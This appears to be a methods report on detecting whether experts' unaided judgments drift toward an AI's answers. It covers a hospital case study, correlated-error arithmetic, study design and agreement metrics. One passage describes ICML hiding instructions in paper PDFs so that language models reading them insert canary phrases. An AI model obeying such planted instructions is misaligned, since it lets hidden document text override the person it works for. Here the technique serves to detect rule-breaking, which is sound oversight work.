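# Measuring whether expert reviewers' unaided judgments drift toward AI over time

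## Why rising agreement with an AI is hard to interpret

Experts in many fields check the work of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Radiologists read scans that a model has also read, and engineers review code that a model wrote. These checks depend on the expert forming a separate view. But after months of working with a model, an expert may start to judge as it does, even when the expert cannot see its answer. An organisation can look for this change by collecting judgments that its experts make without AI help and tracking how often they match the AI's answers to the same cases over time. A rise in agreement is much harder to explain than to compute, as a case from a children's hospital in Toronto illustrates.

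### Induced belief revision at SickKids

Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids), leads a clinic for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that develops when urine does not drain properly. She reads kidney ultrasounds almost daily, looking for signs of an obstruction that may need surgery, and sends some children for a nuclear scan, an invasive test that exposes them to radiation. She also oversaw an AI model that estimates the probability of obstruction from the ultrasound images. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* reports that she gradually became able to anticipate how the model would classify an image. The model was still in a silent trial, meaning that it ran on current patients but its predictions were not used in their care. Over three years, the share of children with hydronephrosis whom she sent for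 nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

Jethro Kwong, a urology resident, and colleagues described the case in a 2024 *NEJM AI* paper, *When the Model Trains You*. They call the change induced belief revision and distinguish two forms. Data-induced belief revision comes from collecting and labelling data, which can leave a clinician with an unconscious intuition about the cases. Model-induced belief revision comes from repeated exposure to a model's inputs and outputs, until the clinician anticipates its predictions on new data. Either can change clinical behaviour when no AI is in use.

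A silent trial should prevent this. *The silent trial* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, co-authored by Rickard, describes a clinical team that was blind to the predictions and a separate research team that recorded them. A clinician who also oversees the model belongs to both teams.

The hospital attributes Rickard's improved reading directly to her exposure to the model and says nothing else in her practice had changed. The timing fits, but one clinician without a comparison group cannot show what would have happened without the model. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) refers to a group of clinicians, but the hospital's account concerns Rickard alone. By the end she had three more years of practice in a clinic that sees up to 100 children a month. The mix of patients may also have shifted, since children in the first silent-trial dataset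 averaged 35 weeks of age, compared with 61 weeks in the original training data. If a colleague with no access to the model had gone from 80% to 60% over the same years, exposure would explain perhaps two points of Rickard's fall. If the colleague had stayed at 80%, the model would look like the main cause, although two clinicians can differ for many other reasons.

The scan share is also an indirect measure. The hospital gives no case-by-case comparison of Rickard's readings with the model's, so fewer scans do not establish that the two converged. A reviewer can also predict a model's answer without agreeing with it. For example, a reviewer may know where a system tends to go wrong, and so be better at checking it.

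### What shared errors cost

Convergence matters for oversight because a second opinion protects against a mistake only when the second judge does not make the same one. Suppose an AI and a human reviewer each examine items for faults, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. If their misses tend to fall on the same faults, the joint figure is higher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

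P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With both rates at 10%, each square root is √0.09 = 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 therefore adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 to the original 0.01, and both judges now miss 3.7% of the faults. Out of 1,000 faults, 37 get past the pair where 10 did before. Put another way, the reviewer used to catch 90 of every 100 faults that the AI missed and now catches 63. The reviewer's own miss rate is still 10%, so an ordinary accuracy test would reveal nothing.

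Agreement would change, but the change would be hard to interpret. In each row below, the AI misses 10% of the faults, and agreement is the share of faulty items that both judges catch or both miss.

| Situation | Reviewer's miss rate | Correlation of misses | Agreement on faulty items | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 0 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| Errors align, accuracy unchanged | 10% | 0.3 | 87.4% | 3.7% |
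| Reviewer improves, errors stay independent | 3.25% | 0 | 87.4% | 0.3% |
| Reviewer improves and errors align | 5% | 0.3 | 89.9% | 2.5% |

Agreement with the AI rises to 87.4% whether the reviewer's errors come to match the AI's or the reviewer gets better, but in the first case about eleven times as many faults get past both. Even a reviewer who halves their own miss rate can leave the combined check worse than it was at the start, if the AI also misses the faults they still miss.

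A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for pairs of language models. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in their text answers. When the team read verdicts from the models' internal activations instead, the averages were 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 within a family. These results don't establish the correlation for a human paired with an AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with generative models that build and test software, treats independence between a given human and a given machine as something to measure, and warns that a badly organised review easily destroys it. Few organisations will have this measurement. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a proposal for auditing how far clinicians' errors overlap with a model's, current reporting standards for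 clinical AI do not appear to require data on whether the two err on the same cases.

Without that figure, a manager may mistake agreement for confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this error as correlation neglect, in which a person treats their own signal and the AI's as independent although they overlap. The expected loss is 1/T + 2λτ/T², where τ is the precision of the AI's signal, T is the combined precision of prior knowledge and both signals, and λ is the degree of overlap. The second term is zero when there is no overlap. As overlap grows, the AI adds less new information, and the person counts the shared evidence twice.

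### Drift, influence and two things easily mistaken for them

The following terms separate an observed change from its cause. An *unaided judgment* is a verdict, score or written assessment that a reviewer gives on a case without AI help and without having seen an AI's answer to it. An *unseen AI answer* is the AI's answer to the same case, recorded but hidden from the reviewer until their judgment is locked. *Exposure* is a reviewer's accumulated experience of an AI's answers to earlier cases. *Drift toward AI* is a rise over time in the similarity between unaided judgments and unseen AI answers, whatever its cause. *AI influence* is the part of that drift that exposure causes.

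"Drift" thus describes a change in judgments, while "AI influence" is a claim about its cause and needs more evidence. In the SickKids terminology, model-induced belief revision would count as AI influence, but data-induced belief revision would not, because labelling images can change a clinician's beliefs before any model has produced an answer. Rickard's case does not show how much each contributed.

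Deferring to advice on the screen is different from drift. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard contrary information, and experiments have found it to be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Automation bias can persist after training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomized trial in which 44 physicians, all graduates of a 20-hour AI literacy course,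 could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

These results concern judgments that people made with the advice in view. A radiologist who follows a wrong AI suggestion on one mammogram may read the next one without AI exactly as before. Agreement in everyday AI-assisted work is therefore weak evidence about drift. It is also ambiguous, because close agreement between risk scores and users' actions may reflect either appropriate reliance or overreliance, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out.

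Reviewers can lose skill without agreeing more with an AI. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a resident who receives a fracture classification and a treatment strategy from an AI at once, and who becomes good at verifying answers without learning to produce them. That resident may be less accurate without the AI. If the reviewer at the table's starting point began to miss 20% of faults, independently of the AI's misses, agreement on faulty items would fall from 82% to 74%. A reviewer's work can also improve as they drift toward an AI that is usually right.

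### What can make agreement rise

At least seven processes can bring unaided judgments and AI answers closer together, and several may operate at once. The most troubling for anyone responsible for oversight is imitation, in which reviewers adopt the AI's habits of judgment, including its mistakes. Vicente and Matute had shown in earlier work that imitation can continue after the AI is removed. Their participants sorted images of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated, a task that people do well unaided. Those who had worked with an AI that made a systematic error kept making the same error after the help stopped. The 2026 experiments repeated the format, with 60 trials followed by 25 without assistance, and a warning about AI errors reduced the carry-over. The disease was fictional, and the first of the new experiments recruited university students with a mean age of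 18.5, so the results establish that imitation happens but not how strongly it affects experienced professionals.

Exposure can also teach people something true. *Knowledge Models as Teaching Aid for Training Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapy Planning* reports that trainees who learned with models built from earlier radiotherapy plans quickly came close to the level of experienced planners. *2-Step Agent* (2026) describes this kind of learning formally. A decision maker first uses a prediction to revise beliefs about the world and then acts on the revised beliefs, so the benefit depends heavily on what the person believed beforehand. Something similar may have happened at SickKids. Cincinnati Children's' *AI Tool Transforms Hydronephrosis Diagnosis* reports later results suggesting that the hydronephrosis model could cut nuclear scans by more than half among patients who do not need surgery.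 If Rickard had learned to recognize the image features that the model relies on, her lower scan rate could reflect better care. It would still count as AI influence, because the definition includes changes for better or worse.

Other explanations, such as shared training, require no exposure to the AI. People who learned from the same textbooks make correlated mistakes even when they work separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* illustrates this with Knight and Leveson's finding about independent teams of programmers. Many models learn from the same textbooks too. A shared background that stays constant can explain high agreement but not a rise. A rise requires some change, such as a professional body issuing a new guideline that is then included in both the reviewers' courses and the next model's training data.

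Two judges who respond to the same visible evidence will agree when it is clear and have difficulty when it is obscure. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that in screening mammography, the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. If a clinic began to receive more clear-cut cases, its radiologists would agree with the AI more often even if none of them judged any differently.

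Reviewers also learn from what happens to their patients. Infants with hydronephrosis typically have an ultrasound every three to six months for several years, so a clinician finds out which swollen kidneys recover and which are operated on. The SickKids developers trained their model on the same outcome, labelling a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. A clinician and a model that both learn to predict surgery will tend to converge, even if the clinician never sees the model's predictions.

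Agreement can rise because the model changes, even if the reviewer's judgments stay the same. The first version of the SickKids model failed in the silent trial, classing all 523 kidneys as obstructed when only 136 were. A clinician who judged every kidney correctly would have agreed with it 26% of the time. The developers traced most of the failure to image file formats. After they corrected this and added the patient's age and the side of the affected kidney, the model correctly identified 98% of the obstructed kidneys and 32% of the others. The same clinician would then have agreed with it about 49% of the time. The team later retrained the model on the original 1,643 kidneys plus the 523 from the trial, which added the clinic's own recent decisions to operate to the training labels.

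An AI can also shift toward a person within a single case. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of diagnostic workflows, examined 58 cases to see whether the AI's output contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. The output contained all three in 3% of cases when the AI worked first and in 48% when it had already seen the clinician's list.

The last possibility is that the judgments were not actually unaided. A reviewer who is short of time may paste a case into a chatbot and submit its answer as their own. This is plausible, since about 70% of the physicians in the trial that NEJM Clinician summarises consulted ChatGPT when doing so was optional. If the chatbot runs on the model under study, or on one that tends to give similar answers, measured agreement between the reviewer and the AI will grow because the reviewer is partly passing on the AI's answers or similar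 ones.

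## Collecting unaided judgments and AI answers the reviewers have not seen

A drift study compares reviewers' unaided judgments with AI answers to the same cases that the reviewers have not seen. Contamination of either is hard to repair later, so before anyone reads the first case, the organisation must decide how to obtain the judgments, how to keep the AI's answers hidden, which version of the AI to compare against, which cases to use, and how to confirm that the reviewers worked unaided.

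### Three ways to obtain unaided judgments

The easiest way to collect unaided judgments is to lock each reviewer's first opinion. The reviewer enters a verdict, and the software time-stamps and locks it before showing the AI's answer. Radiologists call this sequential reading. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes it in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. One option in the guidance is to ask each reader for a yes-or-no clinical decision and then immediately for a finer rating. A drift study should lock both, because a reviewer's rating can move toward the AI's before the decision changes.

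Locking a reviewer's opinion before showing the AI's answer adds a step to every case. Once reviewers have seen the answer, they can no longer give an unaided judgment on that case.

Reviewers who know that help is coming may give a careless first opinion and save their effort for the second look, which would defeat the method. AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* reports this warning from Nishikawa, who noted that radiologists know they will get another chance at the image. The experimental evidence is more reassuring. *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection* (Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues, 2010) compared unaided readings made just before computer help with unaided readings from separate sessions. In one of its two datasets, 19 observers looked for polyps in colon scans from 100 patients. They identified 48.7%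 of the patients with polyps when help was about to follow and 46.6% when it was not. They correctly cleared 91.7% of the other patients when help was about to follow and 92.9% when it was not.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) looked for the same problem in pairs of people who inspected images one after the other. Cymek found no sign of reduced effort when neither partner could see the other's marks, but second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks searched for significantly less time. So a second check does not by itself seem to make the first one careless, but seeing someone else's answer does change how people search. Both results come from short studies, and Cymek's partners were human, so a reviewer who has trusted an AI for two years may behave differently.

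If reviewers grew careless, they would become less accurate, which would usually lower their agreement with an accurate AI and hide a real drift. To discourage careless first readings, FDA suggests that the software never show the computer's output for a random fraction of cases. Readers learn which cases these are only after locking an answer, so any first answer may be their final one. These cases also remain usable in later sessions.

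Accuracy and response time can also help check whether people changed how much effort they put into their first answers. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which people answered first and could revise after seeing an AI recommendation. The experimental treatment had no significant effect on the accuracy or speed of the first answers, so the researchers could rule out a change in effort at that stage. Speed alone would have been a poor guide to effort, because each extra 10 seconds was associated with a fall of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy.

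Periodic test sessions, in which reviewers leave their live work and judge a prepared set of cases without AI, give the organisation more control. The main cost is expert time. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays and paid the companies that supplied most of the radiologists $7.50 to $13.00 per piece. If one case counts as one piece, a session of 60 cases would cost $450 to $780 per reviewer.

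People also behave differently in a test. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a study of screening mammograms, notes that readers who know they are being tested usually detect more disease and raise more false alarms. The FDA says readers may also change their behaviour when they notice that disease is much more common in the test than in their clinic, or when no patient's care depends on the answer. If the distortion is constant, it largely cancels out when the organisation compares one session with the next, but not if someone changes the share of abnormal cases, the instructions or the pay between sessions.

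Airports can test security screeners without a separate test session because checkpoint scanners insert fake threat images into live baggage scans, as Cymek describes. A reviewing organisation could similarly add prepared cases to reviewers' ordinary work. Reviewers who normally see AI output would notice that it was missing from the prepared cases, so some genuine cases would also have to arrive without it.

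The third option is withdrawal, in which the organisation switches the AI off for a period and records ordinary decisions. The judgments come from real work, and reviewers make them without expecting AI help. The drawback is that reviewers lose that help and will miss any faults that only the AI would have caught. Reviewers may also readjust, so judgments from the first day without AI may differ from those made three weeks later, and the analysis should separate the two. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) uses withdrawal to define a *skilling effect*, the difference in outcomes between people who have just lost an algorithm's help and people who never had it. Estimating this effect requires a never-exposed group, ideally one formed by random assignment.

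Test sessions are the best basis for the main measurement in most organisations because only they keep the cases and conditions constant. Locked first opinions can then provide an ongoing check between sessions.

Whichever method an organisation chooses, it has to remove reviewers' access to AI, not just ask them to ignore it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which access alone nearly eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. Participants with access answered more questions but got a smaller share right. Search summaries and autocomplete now also give people advice they didn't ask for, so reviewers using an ordinary office computer may not be working unaided. Every session should include a "cannot tell" option, because adding it only in later sessions will itself change agreement.

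### Recording the AI's answers silently

Hospitals already have a procedure, called a silent trial, for recording an AI's answers without showing them. The University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI* is developing consensus standards for such trials.

*The silent trial*, the methods paper from SickKids, describes how a research team separate from the clinical one ran the model on the ultrasound images from each clinic visit between August and December 2020 and recorded its predictions. The researchers collected the decision about surgery later. Each prediction took less than a minute, and the software saved it locally without sending anything over the internet.

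SickKids used the trial to test whether the model worked. A drift study can use the same arrangement to obtain an AI answer for each case that a reviewer judged alone. Wang and Baiocchi state formally that an algorithm's recommendation exists and can be recorded even when nobody sees it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomized trial in which the AI generated suggestions in the background for consultations where the physician worked without it. Three adjudicators then scored the physicians' diagnoses and the AI's suggestions without knowing which suggestions a physician had seen.

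The AI's answers can still reach reviewers in several ways, including through the patient's file and the worklist. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a "shadow mode" whose outputs never enter the medical record. If the AI moves urgent cases to the top of the worklist, reviewers can infer its answer from a case's position.

Reviewers can also pick up an AI's answer from a colleague. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* examined the UK's system of two readers per mammogram and found that agreement was higher when the first reader was the more experienced of the two, so the readings were not fully independent. If the first reader has used AI, its answer may influence the second reader even if the second never uses the AI.

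The hardest exposure to prevent comes through people who help to build or run the model, such as the nurse practitioner who oversaw it at SickKids. The hospital's methods paper also describes clinicians and nurse practitioners helping to design the interface, and a clinical expert group choosing how sensitive the model should be. These are sensible ways to build a usable tool, but each can teach a future reviewer something about how the model behaves.

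A study can deal with this by listing every role and what each person may see, as *Development and evaluation of multimodal AI for diagnosis and triage*, a protocol for a study of eye disease, does. Those who establish the correct diagnosis never see the AI's output. During the silent stage, those who enter patient data into the AI do not see the correct diagnosis. A drift study also needs to keep anyone who labels data for the model or runs it off the reviewer panel. SickKids reports that Rickard's team similarly suggests limiting a clinician's chances of being influenced, especially where one person provides most of the care. If that person is the only available expert, as may happen in a small clinic, the study can include them but should log which AI answers they saw and analyse their judgments separately.

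The organisation should also check that the AI's answers stayed hidden. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for studies of medical language models, asks researchers to report whether their blinding was effective, for instance by asking evaluators whether they could identify the AI's answers. In a drift study, the organisation could ask reviewers to guess the AI's answer after they lock in their own. If reviewers who have never used the AI guess more accurately than their own verdicts would predict, that suggests a leak. Accurate guesses from experienced users are weak evidence of one, because those users may have learned to anticipate the AI.

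### Fixing the reference model

A product may keep its name while the model behind it changes. If agreement between reviewers and the current model rises from 75% in the first year to 83% in the second, the reviewers' judgments may have moved toward the AI's answers, or the model may have changed so that its answers are closer to the reviewers' judgments. A study therefore needs a *reference model*, a fixed version of the AI with fixed settings, to compare with judgments from every period.

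| Comparison | Only the reviewers changed | Only the model changed |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 reviewers, year 1 model | 75% | 75% |
| Year 2 reviewers, year 2 model | 83% | 83% |
| Year 2 reviewers, year 1 model | 83% | 75% |
| Year 1 reviewers, year 2 model | 75% | 83% |

Comparing each year's reviewers with that year's model gives only the first two rows, which are the same in both columns. The other two rows show whether the reviewers or the model moved. In real data, both will often move, sometimes in opposite directions, so a flat trend in same-year comparisons can hide drift.

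The natural reference is the AI version that reviewers use. If the supplier replaces it halfway through the study, reviewers' judgments may start to drift toward the new version and away from the old one. The study should then score every case with both versions and report a separate trend for each.

A complete record for reproducing a model's answers contains the model version, the prompt, the settings, the software that prepares the input and the raw output. The input software matters because a change of image format ruined the first SickKids silent trial. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 35 of 131 studies of AI for eye images (27%) reported even the model version.

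Earlier conversations can also affect a language model's answer. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* handled this by producing each answer in a new chat with history and memory switched off. It also kept every input and output in full. The reviewer's verdict should never appear in the prompt, because the AI may shift toward it, as happened in the diagnostic workflow trial described earlier.

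Language models can also give different answers to an identical prompt. Suppose a model calls a certain item faulty on 60% of runs. A single run will give the opposite answer 40% of the time, and a majority vote of five runs will do so 32% of the time. It is better to store all the runs and score agreement as the share that match the reviewer's judgment, so this item adds 0.6 to the agreement score if the reviewer calls it faulty. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, makes the answers more consistent, but it may also make them less like the ones reviewers see in daily work, where the supplier chooses the setting.

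Suppliers retire old models, and a model that no longer runs cannot score new cases. The organisation should therefore collect the whole case bank at the start, including the cases that reviewers will not see until the final year, and score all of it while the model is available. The same applies to any *comparison model*, an AI of similar accuracy that the reviewers have never used and that later serves as a check. If the organisation can run a copy of the model on its own machines, it can add cases later.

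### Building the case bank

Reusing the same cases holds difficulty constant, but reviewers may remember them. If the organisation uses new cases instead, they may happen to be easier, which would raise agreement. It can largely avoid both problems by dividing its cases at random into blocks and giving each group of reviewers the blocks in a different order.

| Reviewer group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
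|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
| Second | Block B | Block C | Block D | Block A |
| Third | Block C | Block D | Block A | Block B |
| Fourth | Block D | Block A | Block B | Block C |

No reviewer sees a case twice, but the panel as a whole reads every case in every session. Statisticians call this arrangement a Latin square, and FDA mentions it as one way to randomize a reader study. Reviewers should also be assigned to groups at random, because a strong group that reads an easy block in the last session could still distort the trend. Scans of the same patient should be in the same block. Otherwise, a reviewer may recognise the patient from an earlier session.

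A small set of repeated cases is still worth adding because it shows how often reviewers contradict their own earlier verdicts and how one person's judgment of the same case changes. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same case and says that longer gaps may be advisable. Readers in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* waited at least two weeks, while those in *Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound* waited at least eight weeks, and 11 on average.

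Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a two-week gap between readings of the same patient's X-rays was long enough to keep earlier AI predictions from affecting later readings. In one of their three designs, radiologists read 60 patients' X-rays in four sessions at least two weeks apart. They read them with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, with both, or with neither. Each session included every patient once, with 15 patients in each condition, and the conditions rotated until each radiologist had read every patient's X-rays in all four. The radiologists moved toward an AI prediction when it was on the screen, but not toward one they had seen for the same patient in an earlier session, which suggests that the gap was long enough.

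The team also ran a design with no repeated patients. In another design, radiologists read 50 patients first without AI and then with it. This order keeps the AI's answer from affecting the unaided reading, but it cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look.

The two-week result concerns memory of particular cases. It does not show that general habits of judgment, which a drift study tries to detect, fade in two weeks. An interval of three or more months between test sessions is easily longer than all of these gaps, although a reviewer may remember a very unusual case for years. Reviewers can mark any case they recognise, and researchers can repeat the analysis without those cases.

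The bank also needs protection. FDA advises anyone who reuses test cases to draw them at random from a larger and growing collection, limit how often each one is used, log all access and deny access to the developers. It also recommends new readers for each new study. A drift study has to bring back the same readers, so it cannot follow that recommendation, and the other precautions matter more. The cases must never enter the AI's training data or the reviewers' teaching material.

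Reviewers should receive the same information about each case in every session. In the radiology experiment, the AI received only the X-ray, and the clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. If a hospital added histories to its test sessions in the second year, the radiologists' agreement with an image-only AI could change even though their judgment had stayed the same.

The bank needs enough cases that the AI gets wrong, because on the others a reviewer who imitates the AI looks the same as one who is right. The FDA advises against choosing cases by the software's performance, since this would bias an estimate of how much the software helps. Researchers studying drift can include extra AI errors if they label them and analyse them separately. With a language model, they should use one set of runs to select the errors and another to supply the scores. Otherwise the bank will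 contain cases that the model got wrong only by chance.

Finding those errors requires a standard of truth independent of both the AI and the panel. FDA's options include biopsies, laboratory tests, follow-up examinations and the judgment of other clinicians, who should not also serve as readers. Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai to assess each of 324 past patients from Stanford. They counted an abnormality as present if the five specialists' probabilities averaged more than 50%. They preferred this to medical records because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and because doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients who already look ill.

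An outcome can depend on the panel in less obvious ways. The SickKids developers used later surgery as their standard and acknowledge that this standard depends partly on the surgeon's judgment. If a reviewer on the panel influences who has surgery, the standard will tend to agree with that reviewer's opinion. Outside experts who use the same AI pose a similar risk. If their judgments have also drifted toward the AI's, they will mark some of its mistakes as correct, and the study will miss the errors that are most important to find. It is safest to have people who have not worked with the AI establish the correct answers for the whole bank at the start.

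### Checking that reviewers worked without AI

A reviewer's promise to work without AI is weak evidence that they did. For its 2026 peer review, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had one policy that banned language models and another that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), 398 reciprocal reviewers, who review in return for having their own papers considered, broke rules they had explicitly accepted. ICML rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of all submissions.

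The Slop's *ICML caught LLM-using reviewers with their own medicine* reports that the organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF to include two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A language model that read the file could work both phrases into its review, but a human would almost never write both. The method flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, or roughly 1% of all reviews.

That 1% is a minimum. The total includes reviews written under the permissive rule, so the rate among reviewers who had agreed to the ban was higher. The method also misses anyone who rewrote the model's text or asked it only for a verdict. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers, more than half of researchers said they had used AI while reviewing papers, but that covers all use, including permitted and openly disclosed use. Neither number can be assumed to hold for radiologists or paid annotators,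 whose work and incentives differ.

Even so, the effect of hidden use on measured agreement is easy to calculate. If reviewers working alone would agree with the AI on 82% of cases, and they secretly submit its answer on a share u of cases, measured agreement becomes 82% + u × 18%. With u at 1%, agreement rises by less than a fifth of a percentage point. With u at 30%, it reaches 87.4%, the same figure that correlated errors produced in the earlier example. Constant hidden use raises agreement in every period and makes any real trend look smaller, while hidden use that grows over time can be mistaken for drift.

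Hidden phrases in a document can reveal AI use only if the reviewer uploads the document and the phrases leave traces in a written answer. A one-word verdict on a scan carries no such traces, and a reviewer can photograph the screen with a phone instead of uploading the file. Preventing AI use is more reliable than detecting it. The organisation can have reviewers work in supervised rooms, without phones, on computers that have no internet access. If it cannot supervise every session, it can supervise a random selection. Higher agreement with the AI in the unsupervised sessions would then suggest hidden use, although supervision may itself make people more careful.

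A study can also ask reviewers directly whether they used AI. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required its 2026 reviewers to disclose any use of language models and planned penalties for violations. Penalties may deter use, but they also give reviewers who have already broken the rule a reason to stay silent. A drift study would do better to ask confidentially after each session and not punish honest answers.

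The organisation also needs a rule for judgments it can no longer trust. *AI's latest casualty* reports that ICML deleted all the reviews of any reviewer under the ban who had more than half of their reviews flagged. In a drift study, deleting suspect reviewers will usually reduce the measured drift, because answers copied from the AI agree with it closely. The organisation should therefore set its exclusion rule before anyone calculates agreement, and report the result both with and without the excluded judgments.

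## Measuring agreement, and agreement on the AI's mistakes

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases on which a reviewer's unaided verdict matches the reference model's answer, which the reviewer has not seen. (A match rate, which counts how often a person picks the option that an engine ranks first, is a version of this measure for decisions with many options.) Raw agreement is easy to track because it can be computed without knowing the correct answers. But, as the earlier example of missed faults showed, it can rise either because reviewers improve or because they share more of the AI's mistakes.

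Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes/no cases and gets 900 right. At the start, reviewers are right on 80% of the cases the AI gets right and 80% of the cases it gets wrong. They are right on 720 of the first 900 and wrong on 20 of the other 100. When the reviewers and the AI are both wrong on a yes/no case, they have given the same answer, so they agree on 720 + 20 = 740 cases. A year later they agree on 780 cases.

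In case A, this is because reviewers' accuracy has improved to 85% on all kinds of case, and the errors they share with the AI have fallen from 20 to 15. In case B, reviewers are still right on 80% of cases overall, but shared errors have doubled to 40.

| | Both right | Only AI right | Only reviewers right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 720 | 180 | 80 | 20 | 740 |
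| Case A | 765 | 135 | 85 | 15 | 780 |
| Case B | 740 | 160 | 60 | 40 | 780 |

Reviewers in case A catch 85 of the AI's 100 mistakes, and reviewers in case B catch 60. Raw agreement is 78% in both.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people who answer at random will still agree on some cases. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, the standard measure of *chance-corrected agreement*:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

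Pₒ is raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement that two independent judges would reach by chance, given how often each judge gives each answer. For yes/no cases, Pₑ = y₁y₂ + (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the shares of cases in which the first and second judges answer yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa does not distinguish case A from case B either. If half the cases call for a yes and mistakes fall evenly on both kinds, each judge answers yes half the time and Pₑ is 0.5. Kappa then starts at (0.74 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.48 and rises to 0.56 in both A and B. The correction depends on how often each judge says yes, which doesn't change in this example.

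Kappa also depends on how common each answer is, so it can change even when nobody's judgment does. If only 100 of the 1,000 cases call for a yes, and the reviewers and the AI are as accurate as before on both kinds of case, the AI says yes to 90 of these and, wrongly, to 90 of the others, or 18% of all cases. The reviewers say yes to 80 of these and 180 of the others, or 26%. Raw agreement is still 74%, but chance agreement rises to 0.18 × 0.26 + 0.82 × 0.74 = 0.654 because both mostly say no. Kappa drops from 0.48 to 0.25.

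If a hospital's mix of patients changes between two measurements of kappa, that change alone could therefore create the appearance of drift or hide real drift. Rotating blocks of cases across sessions, as described earlier, keeps the mix steady. A report should still give raw agreement and each judge's share of yes answers next to every kappa, so readers can see which of them changed.

### Error agreement

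The two cases differ in what happens when the AI is wrong. *Error agreement* is how often the reviewer gives the AI's wrong answer on cases the AI gets wrong:

error agreement = cases where the reviewer gives the AI's wrong answer / cases the AI gets wrong

In the example, agreement on the AI's mistakes starts at 20 / 100 = 20%, falls to 15% in case A and rises to 40% in case B. On yes/no cases, it is also the share of the AI's mistakes that a reviewer working alone would miss, which is what a manager responsible for oversight most needs to know.

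When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer counts as agreeing with the AI's mistake only if they give the same wrong answer. If the AI calls a fracture a sprain and the reviewer calls it a dislocation, both are wrong, but their disagreement would at least prompt someone to look again.

A rise in error agreement does not by itself show that the AI has influenced reviewers. Suppose reviewers lose skill and are right on only 70% of all kinds of cases. Error agreement rises from 20% to 30%, even though the AI has not influenced them and raw agreement has fallen to 66%. The remedy is to compare error agreement with reviewers' error rate on the cases the AI gets right. For the less skilled reviewers, both figures are 30%. In case B, error agreement is 40% and the error rate elsewhere is 160 / 900, or 17.8%, so the extra errors are concentrated where the AI errs.

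Some gap may exist before reviewers have any exposure to the AI, because the cases it gets wrong are often hard for people too. The sign of drift is therefore a widening gap on comparable cases, and a comparison model helps to show whether the widening is specific to this AI. Error agreement is also a much less precise estimate than raw agreement here, because it is based on 100 cases rather than 1,000.

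### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a single index that allows for both judges' accuracy. *Error consistency* ignores the verdicts themselves and records only whether each judge was right or wrong. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong. The overlap expected from two independent judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂ is

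c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

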